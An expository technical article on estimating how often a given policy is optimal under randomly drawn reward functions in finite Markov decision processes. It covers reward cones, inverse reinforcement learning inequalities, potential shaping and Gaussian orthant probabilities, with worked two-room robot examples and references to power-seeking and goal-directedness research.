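# Estimating the volume of reward sets under which a policy is optimal

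## Policies, rewards and the probability of being optimal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act from a numerical signal called the reward. Researchers usually fix the reward and look for the behaviour that collects the most of it. Some instead fix the behaviour, draw reward functions at random, and measure how often that behaviour is optimal. AI safety research has used this frequency in two ways. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) used it to study which actions are best for most goals, and whether gaining power is among them. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) used it to score how goal-directed a system is, on the idea that behaviour is more goal-directed if it is optimal for unusually many rewards.

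A policy's probability of being optimal is easy to define but hard to compute except in small cases. Geometrically, it measures the size of a region in the space of all reward functions, and that region is usually tiny.

### Two rooms

A finite Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of choice over time. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions in each state and, for every pair of state and action, a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Textbooks normally include a reward function in the definition. Here the reward function is unspecified, and Turner and colleagues call the resulting model a rewardless MDP.

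Take a robot that is always in one of two rooms, A or B. In either room it can stay or switch, and both actions always succeed. A policy is a rule that names one action for each state, so the robot has four:

- settle in A (stay when in A, switch when in B)
- settle in B (the reverse)
- always stay
- always switch

(Policies that randomise or that remember the past exist too. In a finite discounted MDP they never do better than the best rule of this simple kind, so they can be left aside.)

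Rewards arrive at every step without end, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, keeps their sum finite by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets discounting as a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the process ends and gives no further reward. The robot's γ is 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

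The value of a policy π from a state s is the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, s_0=s\right].$$

*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) explains that the values solve a system of linear equations, so there is no need to sum the infinite series. The solution is $V^\pi = (I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}r^\pi$, where the matrix $P^\pi$ holds the transition probabilities under π and the vector $r^\pi$ holds the rewards of the actions that π takes. For a fixed policy, value is therefore a linear function of the reward, and almost everything that follows depends on this linearity.

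Suppose that staying in A gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. Settling in A has a value of 10 from A and 9 from B, because the first step from B gives no reward. Always staying also has a value of 10 from A, but 0 from B. A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher value from any state, and settling in A is the only optimal policy of the four for this reward.

That reward was a state-action reward, which assigned a number to each pair of a room and an action, four numbers in all. A state reward assigns a number only to each room, so staying in A and switching out of A have the same reward. Turner and colleagues use state rewards. Xu and Rivera let the reward depend on the next state as well, but averaging over next states turns such a reward into a state-action reward. Their environment and the robot's have no randomness, so each action in a given state leads to only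 one next state and no averaging is needed.

Whether rewards depend on states alone or on state-action pairs affects which policies can be uniquely optimal. With state rewards, the robot should settle in the room with the higher reward, and if the rewards are equal, all four policies are optimal. Always switching is never the only optimal policy. Starting from A, its value is about 5.26 r(A) + 4.74 r(B), and settling in the better room always does at least as well. The two weights are the discounted numbers of visits to each room. Turner and colleagues call such a list of weights a visit distribution, and they find that alternating between a pair of states in their own example is likewise never uniquely optimal. With state-action rewards, a large enough reward for switching makes always switching the only optimal policy.

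### Optimal for something, optimal for many things

Being optimal for some reward function does not show that a policy is goal-directed. If every reward is zero, every policy has value zero and is therefore optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that any constant reward has the same effect.

Excluding such cases of indifference still leaves a test that every deterministic policy passes, even one chosen at random, at least for state-action rewards. Suppose the reward is 0 for the actions a policy takes and −1 for all others. Only an agent that departs from the policy then loses reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses this reward to show that any deterministic policy can be the only optimal one. Batra instead starts from a reward for which the policy is one of several optimal ones and adds a small bonus ε each time the agent follows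 it, which makes every alternative action worse by at least ε. With state rewards, the stricter test does exclude some policies, since always staying and always switching can only tie, but it still gives only a yes or no answer.

Policies that all pass the yes-or-no test may still differ in how many reward functions they are optimal for. "How many" can't mean a simple count, because rewards are real numbers and each policy is optimal for infinitely many reward functions. If we plot the robot's state rewards in a plane, with r(A) on one axis and r(B) on the other, settling in A is optimal on the diagonal and everywhere to one side of it, whereas always staying is optimal only on the diagonal. A line has as many points as a half-plane in the set-theoretic sense, so counting would make the two policies equal.

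Area is a better measure, since the diagonal has zero area. However, the half-plane has infinite area, as does any region that contains more than ties. This is because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal, so each region is a cone that extends infinitely from the origin. We can avoid this by restricting the rewards to a box, say between −1 and 1 in each coordinate, and measuring the fraction of the box's volume that the region fills. More generally, we can put a probability distribution on reward functions and measure the probability of the region, with the box as the special case of a uniform distribution. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) does the same to define what it means for something to be useful for "most" final goals. It draws the goal at random from a distribution that stays the same when outcomes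 are swapped.

### Optimality probability

Let D be a distribution over reward functions, and let Π*(R, γ) be the set of policies that are optimal for the reward R. The optimality probability of a policy π is

$$p_D(\pi) = \Pr_{R\sim D}\big[\pi\in\Pi^*(R,\gamma)\big].$$

Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of a set of visit distributions from a given state as the probability that at least one of them belongs to an optimal policy. They separately define the optimality probability of action a in state s as the probability that some optimal policy takes a in s.

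Scoring whole policies by their visit distributions ignores what a policy would do in states it never reaches. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-state example in which no reward can separate two policies by their value from the start, because they differ only in a state the agent never enters. Requiring a policy to be optimal from every state, as in the formula above, avoids the problem.

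The distribution D can be interpreted in different ways. For Turner and colleagues, it expresses uncertainty about what a future agent will optimise. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the model in those terms, with credences over rewards inducing a credence that a given act is optimal. Xu and Rivera start from a given policy and use D more as a way to measure the set of rewards under which that policy is optimal, so they can use a uniform distribution without assuming that a real system got its goals from one. But different choices of D can give very different answers. In the extreme case, a distribution concentrated on a single reward makes every probability 0 or 1.

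For the robot, we can compute the probability that each policy is optimal when rewards are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution. We first draw one reward for each of the four state-action pairs and then, for comparison, one for each room. The third column shows the first set of probabilities multiplied by four, the number of policies.

| Policy | Probability, state-action rewards | Times number of policies | Probability, state rewards |
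|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 0.336 | 1.345 | 0.5 |
| Settle in B | 0.336 | 1.345 | 0.5 |
| Always switch | 0.304 | 1.216 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0.024 | 0.094 | 0 |

Always staying is rarely optimal, because a patient robot in the room with the lower stay reward should usually cross over once and collect the higher reward from then on. Staying put in both rooms is best only if the two stay rewards are close together or the reward for crossing is very low.

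The action probabilities come from adding rows. With state-action rewards, staying is optimal in A with probability 0.336 + 0.024 = 0.360, and switching with probability 0.640. Switching is more likely to be optimal, even though all four rewards come from the same distribution, because a patient robot has roughly three long-run plans (sit in A, sit in B, or go back and forth), and two of them begin in A with a switch.

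### Why the probabilities sum to one

When state-action rewards are drawn from a distribution with a density, exactly one deterministic policy is optimal with probability 1. The rows could be added only because ties between optimal policies therefore have probability 0.

A finite discounted MDP always has at least one optimal policy, so it remains to prove that it almost never has two. Any two different policies, π and π′, choose different actions in some state s. The value of π from s is a linear function of the rewards in which r(s, π(s)) has a weight of at least 1, because the agent collects that reward on the first step. In the value of π′ from s, the same reward has weight 0, because π′ never takes that action in s. The two linear functions are therefore different, and they agree only on a hyperplane, a flat set one dimension lower than the reward space, which has no volume. If both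 policies were optimal, their values from s would be equal, so the reward function would lie on that hyperplane. There are finitely many pairs of policies, so the union of their hyperplanes also has no volume. Turner and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for visit distributions in the same way. *Uniqueness of optimal policies as a generic property* (Ortega-Gutiérrez, Montes-de-Oca and Lemus-Rodríguez, 2016) uses a different method to prove a related result, that for a particular family of discounted MDPs, having several optimal policies is a "fragile" property, which a perturbation of the model removes.

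It follows that the optimality probabilities of all policies sum to 1, and that their average is one divided by the number of policies.

The argument needs both assumptions. Under state rewards, two actions that lead to the same next states with the same probabilities are always equally good, so policies that differ only in that choice tie for every reward, and the sum can exceed 1. A distribution that sets many rewards to exactly zero can also produce ties with positive probability. Choosing any optimal action in each state gives an optimal policy, so if always staying and always switching are both optimal for some reward, the two settling policies are optimal too.

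### The Xu and Rivera score

Xu and Rivera compare two ways of producing a policy. In uniform policy sampling, every policy is equally likely. In uniform reward sampling, one draws the reward of every transition independently and uniformly between −1 and 1 and then takes an optimal policy for the result. The score of a policy π is the ratio of its probabilities under the two procedures. Since uniform policy sampling gives each policy a probability of 1/|Π|, where |Π| is the number of policies, and since ties have probability 0, the ratio is

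$$G(\pi) = p_D(\pi)\cdot|\Pi|.$$

The third column of the table shows this score, but for Gaussian rewards. The policies' probabilities of being optimal sum to 1, so the average score over all policies is exactly 1.

A score of 1 therefore means that the policy is optimal for an average share of rewards. Drawing a reward at random and taking its optimal policy is as likely to select it as picking a policy at random. A score of 100 means that its share is a hundred times the average. Because scores are never negative and average 1, at most one policy in a hundred can score 100 or more. A score of 0 means that the policy is optimal with probability 0, but it may still be optimal for some rewards. For example, always switching is optimal with probability 0 under state rewards, but it is optimal whenever the two rooms have the same reward. Under Xu and Rivera's uniform sampling, no policy scores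 exactly 0. Each policy is strictly best for some reward and remains strictly best under small changes to that reward, so its region has positive volume.

Xu and Rivera give the range of the score as 0 to infinity, but in a finite MDP the score cannot exceed the number of policies, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The robot's policies could score at most 4.

A high score may not indicate goal-directedness. It shows that the behaviour fits many goals, but not that the system could pursue any of them on request, because a policy is one fixed table of actions that stays the same when the reward changes. This counts against Xu and Rivera's argument that a policy which does well for many rewards shows an ability to generalise across tasks. Another reason for caution is that the robot scores 1.216, above average, for going back and forth for ever, because state-action rewards can be given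 for the switching itself.

If γ shrinks to 0 and the state-action rewards are independent and identically distributed, the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward, so every policy becomes equally likely to be optimal and every score goes to 1. Any differences at higher γ come entirely from how present choices affect later ones, and a measure of goal-directedness ought to pick up something like this.

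Xu and Rivera's case study has 10 states with 4 actions in each and γ = 0.9. This gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 policies, so the average optimality probability is a little under one in a million. Even a policy with a score of 100 is optimal for only about one random reward in 10,486.

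## The rewards that make a policy optimal form a cone

In Xu and Rivera's case study, a policy is optimal exactly when the reward satisfies thirty linear inequalities, so we don't have to compare the policy directly with the 1,048,575 others. The same inequalities define the region of rewards whose probability we want.

### One-step deviations are enough

Fix a policy π and ask what happens if the agent deviates from it once. It takes some action a in state s and follows π from then on. The value of doing this is

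$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s'),$$

and the advantage of the action is the gain over not deviating, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. The action that π itself takes has advantage 0. Since $V^\pi$ is linear in the reward, so is every advantage.

A policy is optimal from every state exactly when none of its advantages is positive. It may seem surprising that single deviations suffice, because a rival policy can deviate again and again. But the value of any rival π′ splits into the advantages it collects along its way:

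$$V^{\pi'}(s) - V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,\pi'(s_t))\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right].$$

This holds because each advantage can be written as the reward at that step, plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. When we add the advantages up with their discounts, the value terms cancel in pairs, leaving the rival's total discounted reward minus $V^\pi(s)$.

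If no advantage is positive, every term on the right is zero or negative, so no rival does better. If the advantage of some action a in state s is positive, let π′ copy π everywhere except in s, where it takes a. From s, the first term is positive and no later term is negative, so π′ does better and π was not optimal. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) proves the corresponding result for problems with a fixed number of steps. It adds that a policy is the only optimal one if every action it doesn't take has a strictly negative advantage.

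With S states and A actions in each, there are S(A − 1) inequalities, one for each action π does not take in each state. Each inequality is linear in the reward and has no constant term, so the rewards that satisfy it form a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. The reward cone is the intersection of these half-spaces.

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of any advantage, so the set of rewards for which π is optimal is a cone. The cone is convex because, if π is optimal for two rewards, its advantages under their sum are sums of non-positive numbers, which makes π optimal for the sum as well. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves that the corresponding set is also a convex cone when states and actions are continuous.

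### The matrix form of Ng and Russell

The inequalities come from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the state rewards under which a given policy is optimal. More recent work calls these rewards the feasible reward set or, as in *Reward Compatibility* (2025), the feasible set.

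Their condition is easiest to write if we relabel the actions so that the policy's choice in every state has the name a₁. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes action a in every state, and let R be the vector of state rewards. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of course slides, starts from the observation that the agent collects R(s) in s whichever action it takes. The actions differ only in where they lead, so a₁ is best everywhere when $P_{a_1}V^\pi$ is at least $P_aV^\pi$ in every entry. Substituting $V^\pi=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ gives the form that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* also presents:

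$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0 \quad\text{for every } a\neq a_1.$$

The symbol ⪰ means that every entry of the vector is at least zero. Each alternative action has one such vector, with one entry per state.

State-action rewards need one more term. If $r_a$ lists the reward of action a in every state, the condition becomes

$$(r_{a_1}-r_a) + \gamma(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}r_{a_1} \succeq 0.$$

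The first bracket is the immediate reward the agent gives up by deviating, and the rest is the later value it gives up. When rewards depend only on the state, the first bracket is zero, and dividing by γ gives Ng and Russell's inequality.

Ng and Russell wanted to use this result to recover a single reward, so it was a problem for them that many rewards qualified. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy and proposes heuristics for picking one reward from the set, preferably one under which the observed policy does clearly better than other policies. Computing an optimality probability instead requires measuring the size of the whole set.

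### Free directions

A state-action reward for Xu and Rivera's environment consists of 40 numbers (10 states times 4 actions). Only 30 inequalities define the cone, so the reward can change in at least 10 independent directions without affecting any of them.

There are exactly 10 free directions, because the 30 inequalities are independent. The reward of each action that π does not take appears only in that action's inequality. If we set the rewards of the actions π takes to zero, every value is zero, and the advantage of each remaining action equals its reward. The advantages can therefore take any combination of values. In general, there are SA − S(A − 1) = S free directions.

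All of them come from potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, the state's potential, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The added term subtracts the potential of the state the agent leaves and adds the discounted potential of the state it enters. Over a whole trajectory, these potentials cancel except for the first, so the value of every policy from s falls by Φ(s). The value of every one-step deviation falls by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. The course notes *Inverse RL* state a well-known theorem that an added term preserves the optimal policy for all transition probabilities and all original rewards only if it has this form. In a single MDP, many other changes also keep a given policy optimal because the reward stays inside the cone, but they alter the advantages.

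A constant shift is the simplest case. Giving every state the potential −c/(1 − γ) adds c to every reward.

Values and advantages thus give us a second set of coordinates for rewards. Any reward can be written as

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') + A(s,a),$$

where A(s, a) is zero for the actions π takes. The reward lies in π's cone exactly when the other A(s, a) are zero or negative, and the S numbers V(s) can be anything. Lindner and colleagues give an explicit description of the same kind for a fixed number of steps. With it, producing examples of rewards that make a policy optimal is trivial: choose any values and any non-positive advantages. The hard part is finding what share of a given reward distribution such examples make up.

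Once we remove the free directions, S(A − 1) dimensions remain, and the cone has S(A − 1) facets, the flat pieces that make up its boundary. A cone with as many facets as dimensions is called simplicial. In two dimensions it is a wedge, and in three it is a three-sided corner whose angles need not be right angles. In the advantage coordinates, the facets do meet at right angles, and the cone takes up a fraction $1/2^{S(A-1)}$ of the space. That fraction is not the optimality probability, because the change of coordinates distorts angles and independent rewards produce dependent advantages.

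### The view from the policies

The same cone appears if we start from what policies do. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy by its occupancy measure, a visit distribution that counts each action in each state separately. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The occupancy measures of all policies, including randomising ones, fill a polytope (a many-dimensional polyhedron) with S(A − 1) dimensions. The paper plots a case with two states and two actions, where the polytope is a flat figure in four-dimensional space.

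Finding an optimal policy means finding the point of this polytope that lies furthest in the direction of the reward. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners of the polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. If the agent can start in any state, each deterministic policy has its own corner. Its reward cone is the set of directions in which that corner is the furthest point, which geometers call the normal cone at the corner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines the feasible reward set as this normal cone, restricted to rewards that are non-negative and sum to 1 so that scale no longer matters.

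For three states with two actions each, *Algebraic optimization of sequential decision problems* (2022) plots a three-dimensional polytope whose corners, edges and faces are arranged like those of a cube. Its eight corners are the eight deterministic policies. Three edges meet at each corner, and each edge connects it to a policy that differs in one state. Each facet of a policy's reward cone corresponds to one of these edges. When a reward crosses a facet, one advantage turns positive, and the optimal policy changes its action in the corresponding state. Together, the cones of all policies cover the whole reward space and overlap only along their boundaries.

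Karwowski and colleagues also use this geometry to compare two rewards. They project both onto the space of occupancy measures and take the angle between the projections. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

### The robot's four cones

The robot has two rooms and two actions, so there are four rewards, and a policy is optimal when they satisfy two inequalities. Let a and b be the rewards for staying in A and B, and c and d the rewards for switching out of A and B.

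A robot that always stays has value a/(1 − γ) in A and b/(1 − γ) in B. If it switches once in A and then stays in B, it gets c + γb/(1 − γ). Always staying is at least as good if a/(1 − γ) ≥ c + γb/(1 − γ), and multiplying by 1 − γ gives a ≥ (1 − γ)c + γb. The other seven inequalities follow in the same way.

| Policy | No gain from deviating in A | No gain from deviating in B |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | a ≥ (1 − γ)c + γb | b ≥ (1 − γ)d + γa |
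| Settle in A | (1 + γ)a ≥ c + γd | b ≤ (1 − γ)d + γa |
| Settle in B | a ≤ (1 − γ)c + γb | (1 + γ)b ≥ d + γc |
| Always switch | (1 + γ)a ≤ c + γd | (1 + γ)b ≤ d + γc |

Every inequality appears twice, once in each direction, so the eight entries describe only four boundaries. For example, the policy that always stays and the policy that settles in A differ only in what the robot does in B, and their cones meet where b = (1 − γ)d + γa.

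The two inequalities for always staying can be combined into a condition on the difference between the stay rewards:

$$(1-\gamma)(c-b) \;\le\; a-b \;\le\; (1-\gamma)(a-d).$$

Always staying is optimal only if a − b lies in an interval of width (1 − γ)(a + b − c − d), where a and b are the rewards for staying in states A and B, and c and d are the rewards for switching out of them. For example, if a = 1 and switching earns no reward, b must lie between 0.9 and about 1.11 when γ = 0.9, and between 0.99 and about 1.01 when γ = 0.99.

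We can also measure the thinning as an angle. If we project the four-dimensional reward space at right angles to its two free directions, each cone becomes a wedge in a plane, and the always-stay wedge has an opening angle θ with

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma^2}.$$

The angle is 90 degrees when γ = 0, about 48 degrees at 0.5, 8.5 degrees at 0.9 and 0.8 degrees at 0.99. An angle of 8.5 degrees is 0.024 of a full circle, which is the value in the earlier table. When γ is close to 1, the angle is roughly √2 (1 − γ) radians. In the limit, the two inequalities require a = b, which defines a hyperplane with no volume.

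The other three cones remain substantial in size. As γ approaches 1, their inequalities reduce to checking which average reward is highest, and this determines the optimal policy. The average is a for staying in A, b for staying in B, and (c + d)/2 for alternating between them.

### What changes with state rewards

State rewards are state-action rewards that are equal across the actions in each state. Their cones are therefore slices through the state-action cones above, and a slice through a simple shape can look quite different from the whole shape.

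For the robot, c = a and d = b on the slice. Both inequalities for settling in A then become a ≥ b, the half-plane described earlier. Always staying requires both a ≥ b and b ≥ a, so it is optimal only on the diagonal a = b.

In larger problems, slices can have more facets than dimensions. There are still S(A − 1) inequalities, but the reward has only S components, and a constant shift is the only direction guaranteed not to affect the inequalities. With 10 states and 4 actions, that means 30 inequalities in 9 dimensions. Some may be redundant, but not necessarily enough to make the cone simplicial.

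In a small example, a robot chooses one of five coin tosses, each of which sends it to one of two rooms: 1 or 2, 1 or 3, 1 or 4, 2 or 3, 2 or 4. It can't leave the room it lands in. The toss between rooms 1 and 2 is optimal when each of those rooms has at least as high a reward as room 3 and as room 4. None of these four inequalities follows from the other three, so the cone has four facets. It can be described in three dimensions, because the starting room's reward and a constant added to every reward don't affect which toss is optimal.

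Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort problems with state rewards into three regimes, according to which rewards satisfy Ng and Russell's inequalities:

- no reward other than zero makes the policy optimal
- some non-zero rewards do, but only in a tie
- some reward makes the policy strictly optimal

No policy falls in the "no reward" regime as stated, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal. If we ignore constant shifts, the regime includes policies such as always staying. The cone has positive volume only when some reward makes the policy strictly optimal. Turner and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call a visit distribution non-dominated if it is strictly best for some reward at some discount factor.

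Komanduru and Honorio also point out that an arbitrarily small error in estimated transition probabilities can turn a tie-only problem into one with strict solutions or one with none. A computed volume could then be positive when the true volume is zero.

### Policies that randomise

Suppose the robot tosses a coin in room A to decide whether to stay. This can be optimal only if staying and switching are equally good there, since otherwise the robot would do better by always taking the better action. The condition that Lindner and colleagues prove covers such policies by requiring every action that the policy takes with positive probability to have advantage 0.

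Each additional action that the policy mixes in a state replaces an inequality with an equation and lowers the cone's dimension by one. If state-action rewards are drawn from a distribution with a density, the policy has zero probability of being optimal when even one such equation must hold. A policy that gives every action some probability in every state is optimal only if all advantages are zero. This leaves only the free directions, under which all policies are equally good.

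Neural-network policies commonly assign every action a positive probability. Such a policy has an optimality probability of zero, even if it picks the same action 99.9% of the time. To get a useful number, one has to first replace it with a deterministic policy, for instance one that always takes the original policy's most probable action.

State rewards allow an exception: mixing two actions with identical transition probabilities costs nothing.

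### Testing whether a reward lies in the cone

The inequalities give a membership test for a policy π and a reward r:

1. Solve the S linear equations for the values of π under r.
2. Use these values to compute the advantage of every action that π doesn't take.
3. Accept r if no advantage is positive, and reject it otherwise.

Suppose γ = 0.9, staying earns 1 in A and 0.95 in B, and switching earns 0. The policy of always staying has value 10 in A and 9.5 in B. Switching once from A and then staying would give 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55, an advantage of −1.45. Switching once from B would give 0.9 × 10 = 9, an advantage of −0.5. Both advantages are negative, so the reward is in the policy's cone. If we lower the stay reward in B to 0.85, the value of B drops to 8.5 while switching still gives 9, so the advantage is +0.5 and the reward is outside the cone.

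The test works without finding an optimal policy. Policy iteration, a standard method for solving an MDP, evaluates a policy in the same way, switches to actions with positive advantages, and repeats until there are none. The membership test stops after the first evaluation, which in Xu and Rivera's environment means solving 10 equations and checking 30 signs. The matrix $(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$ does not depend on the reward, so it can be computed once and reused for any number of rewards. Each further test then needs only multiplications and additions.

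The test requires π to be optimal from every state. If only one starting state matters, the test can wrongly reject a policy for a poor choice in a state it never reaches. The rewards that make a single action optimal, rather than a whole policy, form a union of cones, one for each policy that takes the action.

The other limitation is the size of the state space, because the test has to check every state. *Reward Compatibility* argues that the feasible set cannot be estimated efficiently from data when the state space is large, even in linear MDPs, whose structure usually makes large problems manageable.

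## Exact answers for Gaussian rewards

Suppose we draw each reward independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a reward vector r is then proportional to exp(−‖r‖²/2). This depends only on the vector's length, so all directions are equally likely. Whether a reward vector lies in a cone depends only on its direction, so the optimality probability is the fraction of all directions that the cone contains, called the cone's solid angle. In a plane, this is the opening angle divided by 360 degrees, so the 8.5-degree wedge for always staying gave 0.024.

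The same argument fails for uniform rewards in a box, because a box extends further towards its corners than towards its faces.

A closely related problem in linear programming is to find the right-hand sides of the constraints for which a given basis stays feasible. A basis is a set of columns that determines the solution, and a solver returns one. The right-hand sides that keep it feasible form a simplicial cone. *On the 100% Rule of Linear Programming* (Fampa and Lee, 2026) uses the solid-angle identity to measure the fraction of this cone that a quick test identifies. In three dimensions, the median fraction was 0.49 for random bases with Gaussian entries. Reward cones are the counterpart for the objective function. One can write an MDP as a linear program whose bases are policies and whose objective coefficients are rewards. A policy's reward cone then contains the objectives for which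 its basis stays optimal.

### From rewards to advantages

The reward space of Xu and Rivera's environment has 40 dimensions, but the probability depends only on the 30 advantages of the actions that the policy doesn't take. Let $r_\pi$ be the vector of rewards for the actions the policy takes, one per state, and let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the vector of all other rewards. The advantages of the untaken actions are

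$$A = r_{\text{off}} - N r_\pi.$$

The matrix N has one row for each untaken action and one column for each state. Its row for action a in state s is

$$(e_s-\gamma p_{sa})^\top (I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1},$$

where $e_s$ has a 1 in the position of s and zeros elsewhere, and $p_{sa}$ lists the probabilities of the next states. The row gives the weight of each of the policy's own rewards in the value that the agent loses by deviating.

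A linear function of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian, so the advantages have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = I + NN^\top.$$

The identity matrix comes from the independent rewards of the actions the policy does not take. The second term comes from the rewards of the actions it does take, which enter many advantages and make them dependent.

The policy is optimal when no advantage is positive. Negating a zero-mean Gaussian vector doesn't change its distribution, so the probability that all advantages are at most zero equals the probability that all are at least zero, which is the orthant probability of Σ in S(A − 1) dimensions.

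Fitisone and Zhou (2023) reach the same reduction geometrically in *Solid Angle Measure of Polyhedral Cones*. They prove that if a cone is the orthogonal sum of a smaller cone and a linear subspace, it has the same solid angle as the smaller cone. The S free directions of potential shaping form such a subspace, so removing them leaves the solid angle unchanged.

They also prove that the solid angles of orthogonal parts multiply. If an environment consists of regions that the agent can't travel between, we can compute each region's probability separately and multiply them. At γ = 0 every state is such a region, and each policy has probability $1/A^S$.

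### Two inequalities

For two inequalities, the orthant probability has a closed form that depends only on the correlation ρ between the two advantages:

$$p = \frac14 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

If the advantages are independent, each inequality holds with probability 1/2 and both hold with probability 1/4. Positive correlation raises the probability that both hold, and negative correlation lowers it.

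The robot with two rooms has two inequalities per policy. As before, a and b are the rewards for staying in A and B, and c and d are the rewards for switching out of them. If the robot always stays and γ = 0.9, its two advantages are

- switching once in A: c − 10a + 9b
- switching once in B: d − 10b + 9a

Each has variance 1 + 100 + 81 = 182. Their covariance is (−10)(9) + (9)(−10) = −180, so their correlation is −180/182, or about −0.989. The correlation is strongly negative because a high reward for staying in A discourages the robot from leaving A but encourages it to leave B. The formula gives a probability of 0.024.

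If the robot settles in A, the advantage of switching in A is c + 0.9d − 1.9a, and the advantage of staying in B is b − 0.1d − 0.9a. A high reward a now lowers both advantages. Their correlation is 0.516, and the probability that the policy is optimal is 0.336. By symmetry, both values are the same for settling in B. For always switching, the correlation is 0.332 and the probability is 0.304.

We can repeat the calculation with γ left as a symbol and see how the probabilities change with patience:

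| Policy | Correlation | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | −γ/(1 − γ + γ²) | 25% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Always switch | γ/(1 + γ + γ²) | 25% | 29.6% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| Settle in A | γ²/√(1 + γ² + γ⁴) | 25% | 28.5% | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Settle in B | γ²/√(1 + γ² + γ⁴) | 25% | 28.5% | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Each column sums to 100% because the four wedges together fill the plane. At γ = 0.9, their angles are about 8.5 degrees for always staying, 109.4 for always switching, and 121.05 for each of the two settling policies.

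At γ = 0.5, always switching is the policy most likely to be optimal, ahead of both settling policies. The order reverses when γ exceeds about 0.618. A measure of goal-directedness built on these probabilities would therefore rank the same behaviours differently depending on γ.

### Three inequalities

Three inequalities also have a closed form, with one correlation for each pair of advantages:

$$p = \frac18 + \frac{\arcsin\rho_{12}+\arcsin\rho_{13}+\arcsin\rho_{23}}{4\pi}.$$

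This formula comes from the area of a triangle on a sphere. Three half-spaces cut a triangle out of the unit sphere, and the angle at each corner is π/2 plus the arcsine of the corresponding correlation. The triangle's area is the sum of its angles minus π, and dividing by the sphere's area, 4π, gives the formula. If we know the cone's three edges rather than its inequalities, we can use a formula that Fitisone and Zhou trace back to Euler and Lagrange.

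A single state with four actions provides a simple check of the formula. Each advantage is the difference between an untaken action's reward and the reward of the policy's own action, so every pair of advantages has correlation 1/2. The arcsine of 1/2 is π/6, and the formula gives 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, the correct value for four interchangeable actions.

In a less trivial case, three rooms form a ring, and in each room the robot can stay or move on to the next. With γ = 0.9, the advantages for the policy that always stays have variance 182 and pairwise covariance −90, so each correlation is about −0.495. This policy is optimal with probability 0.0015, or for about one random reward in 660. The policy that always moves on has correlations of about 0.249 and is optimal with probability 0.185. The average probability over the eight policies is 0.125. With a third room, always staying requires three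 stay rewards to be nearly equal instead of two, and its probability of being optimal falls from 0.024 to 0.0015.

Few problems are this small. A problem has exactly three inequalities only if it has one state with four actions, one state with three actions and another with two, or three states with two actions each (states with a single action add none). Larger problems need an integral or an infinite series. Fitisone and Zhou know of no neat closed formula for polyhedral cones in more than three dimensions, and computing volumes exactly is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

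### Genz's method

The standard numerical method for orthant probabilities is one that Alan Genz published in 1992. Botev (2016), in *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions*, reports that it is the default in Fortran, Matlab and R, and that extensive comparisons found it the most accurate across a wide range of test problems. It handles one inequality at a time:

1. Factor Σ as $LL^\top$, where L has zeros above its diagonal. If X is a vector of independent standard Gaussians, LX has covariance Σ. The first inequality now involves only X₁, the second only X₁ and X₂, and so on.
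2. Compute the probability that X₁ satisfies the first inequality. Then draw X₁ from the part of the Gaussian that satisfies it.
3. With X₁ fixed, the second inequality restricts X₂ to a range. Compute the probability of that range, draw X₂ from it, and continue in the same way to the last inequality.
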